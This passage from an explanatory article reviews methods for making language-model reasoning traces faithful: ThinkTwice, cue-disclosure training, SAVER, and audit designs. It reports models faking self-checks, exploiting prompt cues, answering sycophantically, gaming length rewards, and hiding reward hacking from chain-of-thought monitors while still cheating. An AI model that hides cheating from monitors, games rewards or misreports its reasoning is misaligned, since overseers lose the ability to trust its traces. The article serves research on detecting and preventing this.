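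Yao and colleagues also report better reasoning quality. DeepSeek-V3 rated the traces for overthinking, skipped work, repetition and disorder, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 72.1 to 79.3 out of 100. The higher score means that the text reads better, not that it is more faithful. An editor aiming for coherence might well delete the line "my teacher got 71, so I'll go with that", and nothing in the reward would discourage the deletion.

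### Rewarding real improvement

*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) directly trains a model to get better at finding its own mistakes, which none of the previous methods does. The model first tries to solve a batch of problems and learns from whether its answers were right. The software then picks one attempt at each problem at random, shows it to the model and asks the model to review and improve it, without revealing whether the attempt was right. In both stages, the reward depends only on the final answer.

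This penalises the most harmful kind of fake self-refinement, because a review that keeps a wrong answer gets no reward. A review that invents an error in a right answer also gets no reward if the model changes the answer as a result. The mistakes are the model's own, unlike those in Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning data.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on AIME problems. The score is pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right.

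| Training | First solutions | After one revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 29.2% | 45.3% | 16 points |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 48.9% | 10 points |
| ThinkTwice | 44.1% | 60.4% | 16 points |

Jiao and colleagues emphasise the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, where ThinkTwice leads by 5 points before revision and 11.5 after. But the original model gained just as much from revising as the ThinkTwice model. Both training methods improved first solutions, but ordinary training seems to have weakened the model's ability to revise, while ThinkTwice seems to have preserved it. ThinkTwice may even have strengthened revision somewhat, since gains are harder to achieve from a higher starting point. In the other model tested, OLMo3-7B, revision on AIME added 10 points with ThinkTwice training and 6.5 points in the original model.

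A second attempt can succeed by luck, and pass@4 rewards variety as well as accuracy, so two other results are more convincing. When each model revised solutions written by the others, the ThinkTwice model scored highest whichever model had written the first solution. On the training problems, it also turned fewer right solutions into wrong ones. The share fell almost to zero in the second half of training, while the share under ordinary training was consistently more than five times that of the best ThinkTwice version.

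ThinkTwice adds about 3% to training time over the same number of steps. Its reward doesn't depend on the content of the review, so a model that corrects 74 to 84 without mentioning it gets the same credit as one that explains the correction. A model can also report an error that didn't exist and still be rewarded if its final answer is right. ThinkTwice is a fix for the behaviour, but an auditor would have to measure separately whether the model's descriptions of its checking have become more accurate.

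### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

Other methods try to make the reasoning text more truthful, whether or not the answers improve. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt has influenced it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. They then train the model with reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards wrong answers and uses different cues to point to them. This tests whether the model still acknowledges the influence of cues when it is rewarded for exploiting them.

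The aim is to make the model's exploitation of the cues visible in the trace, not to stop it. Disclosure rose from 11% to 94%, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025), Scale AI's summary of research done there.

A model could score well on disclosure by always saying the cue influenced its answer, even when it didn't. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, guard against this by checking the trace against the model's own behaviour. They run the model on a question with a cue and again without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and answer from the first run and predicts the answer from the second run. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

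In the pens problem, suppose the model answers 71 with the teacher's remark and 69 without it. A trace containing "I get 69, but I'll go with the teacher's 71" lets the simulator correctly predict 69 for the prompt without the remark. If the model would have answered 71 even without the remark, the same sentence leads the simulator to the wrong prediction, and the trace fails.

When a trace fails, the model rewrites it until the simulator predicts correctly, with a limit of ten attempts. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the failed one less likely. Hase and Potts score the result with the geometric mean of two rates:

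G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

On logic questions, training raised the share of influenced answers that the monitor detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across four datasets, G-mean for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points. G-mean is 0 for a monitor that always or never raises an alarm. A monitor that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the traces.

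In one example, a user asks whether it was unacceptable for someone to eat the last doughnut after their husband had said he was saving it, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answers no and argues that taking the doughnut was minor. After training, it writes in its trace that the act is typically judged unacceptable and that it would answer yes, but that it will "align with your perspective". It still answers no, so it is as sycophantic as before, but a reader can now see the sycophancy in the trace.

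Hase and Potts kept six cues out of training. On general-knowledge questions with these cues, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 81% after training. Results were weaker for cues against an option, such as marking it as incorrect. In another model, Qwen3-235B, training raised G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The model seems to have learned to disclose only some kinds of influence.

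The gains were also much smaller on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. There the simulator's accuracy improved by about two points, sometimes because the model's answers had become more consistent rather than because its traces were more informative. Training on one kind of variation did not transfer to the other. The model's accuracy on the questions usually fell by one or two points, but Hase and Potts expect that rewarding correct answers would prevent this.

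In their own comparison, their method improved G-mean by 27 points, compared with 5 for Turpin and colleagues' method. G-mean penalises false disclosures, which Turpin and colleagues' method wasn't designed to avoid, so the comparison favours the newer method. But false disclosures do matter to an auditor, who would waste time investigating influences that had no effect.

### Repairing steps before an agent acts

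An agent can act on a bad reasoning step or store it in memory, where later steps will treat it as a fact. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to catch such steps before that happens. Their system, SAVER, has a model write four lines of reasoning in different styles, such as one that starts from assumptions and one that starts from evidence. SAVER picks two that differ in structure and audits them for six faults, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and unjustified inferences. Each fault comes with a condition that the repair must meet. The model edits only the faulty steps, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

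In one case, the agent needed an arena's seating capacity and guessed 3,700 because similar arenas hold 3,500 to 4,000. The audit flagged the guess, and the repair improved on it by substituting a figure from a source.

The overall evidence is less clear. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 81.4% of SAVER's traces had no detected faults, compared with 24.9% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But Yuan and colleagues measured this with the same audit procedure that guides the repairs, and SAVER should do well on an audit it edits its traces to pass.

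In Yuan and colleagues' ablation, only 33.7% of traces were free of detected faults without the repair stage, yet 44.0% of answers were exactly right, compared with 43.7% for the full system. Repair more than doubled the share of traces without detected faults but barely changed accuracy. The repaired steps may be better supported, which is useful when an agent will reuse them. They may also be more convincing reasons for answers the model had already reached. Yuan and colleagues call the result "faithful", but their audit tests whether each step has support, not whether it produced the answer.

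### When training improves only the appearance

The most serious risk in any of these fixes is that training improves how a trace looks without changing the behaviour. The best-known demonstration is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised traces that a monitor flagged during training (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model largely stopped writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks but kept cheating.

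This happens because a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and only the second option also keeps the reward for passing the task. Later evidence of the same effect comes from Google's small experimental run for Gemini 4 Argon, where unmentioned exploits became about three times as common once training acted on the trace. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls one version of this effect "logical camouflage" and notes that it persists even when training supervises individual steps.

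Rewards for good-looking text can also fail in cruder ways. *Chart-RVR* (2025) trained models to reason about charts and rewarded longer traces. Some traces filled with line breaks or repeated characters, so it raised the length reward in stages and gave no reward for more than five line breaks in a row. That stops the line breaks, but a model could still satisfy the rule by repeating a phrase such as "let me double-check that".

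For fake self-refinement, almost every obvious reward on the text has this problem:

- A reward for announcing corrections encourages invented errors.
- A penalty for "wait" encourages the same empty check in other words, and the experiments that blocked such words showed that models readily find alternatives.
- A grader that reads the model's self-critique and marks down admitted flaws teaches the model to declare its work correct.

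Disclosure training also acts on the trace, so the same concern applies to it. In Hase and Potts's method, however, the text alone can't earn the reward. A claim that a cue influenced the answer has to match what the model does when the cue is absent. This protection extends only to the comparisons used in training, as the results for cues against an option showed. Disclosure training also conflicts with OpenAI's policy of keeping training pressure off the trace, although following that policy doesn't teach a model to report an influence it has no need to write down. A developer who wants both could train one copy for disclosure and keep an untouched copy for comparison.

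### Telling a real fix from a cosmetic one

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop faking its checks, and the share of rechecks that readers label fake falls from 60% to 15%. The model may now use its checks, or it may have learned to write checks that look independent, such as 70 + 14 = 84, and then answer 59 anyway because line 2 still has 74. A reader applying the rubric would label the second case a real correction if they looked only at the 84, because the failure appears in the answer.

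These invented figures show what would separate the two models:

| Measured on fresh problems | Before | Cosmetic fix | Real fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecks of wrong work that readers label fake | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong first answers that the model corrects | 10% | 11% | 30% |
| Planted errors that it recovers from | 50% | 51% | 75% |
| Right first answers that it spoils | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The first row depends on how the text reads, and the other three depend on what happens to the answer. The third is a causal test because the auditor creates the error and knows what an effective check would have to change. An auditor can also apply the True-Thinking Score to the new checks to see whether the model uses them.

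These tests must not have been used in training. At a minimum, the problems should be new. The planted errors should also be of new kinds, so that a model trained on altered numbers is tested on a misread question or a false premise. The software that judges the traces should differ from whatever supplied the reward, a condition that the evaluation of SAVER does not meet. Hase and Potts's cues against an option are a good example of a demanding test. They differed from the training cues in the type of influence as well as the wording, and revealed a limit that similar cues would have missed.

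The developer should also compare the fixed model with a control, a copy that had the same amount of training without the fix, because more training of any kind can raise accuracy. Sample size matters too, because wrong first answers are scarce. With 200 of them for each model, a rise from 10% to 30% is far too large to be chance, but a rise from 10% to 14% could easily be due to chance.

Fixes that save computation need a different test. A method that suppresses needless rechecks can also suppress the few that correct mistakes, and average accuracy can hide that loss. The auditor should therefore collect problems on which the original model corrected itself and count how many the faster version still gets right.

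Even a good held-out test becomes less reliable when a developer reuses it to choose between versions of a fix. If the developer tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best recovery rate, some of the apparent gain will come from luck or a better fit to that particular test. The final audit therefore needs errors and problems that weren't used to make that choice.
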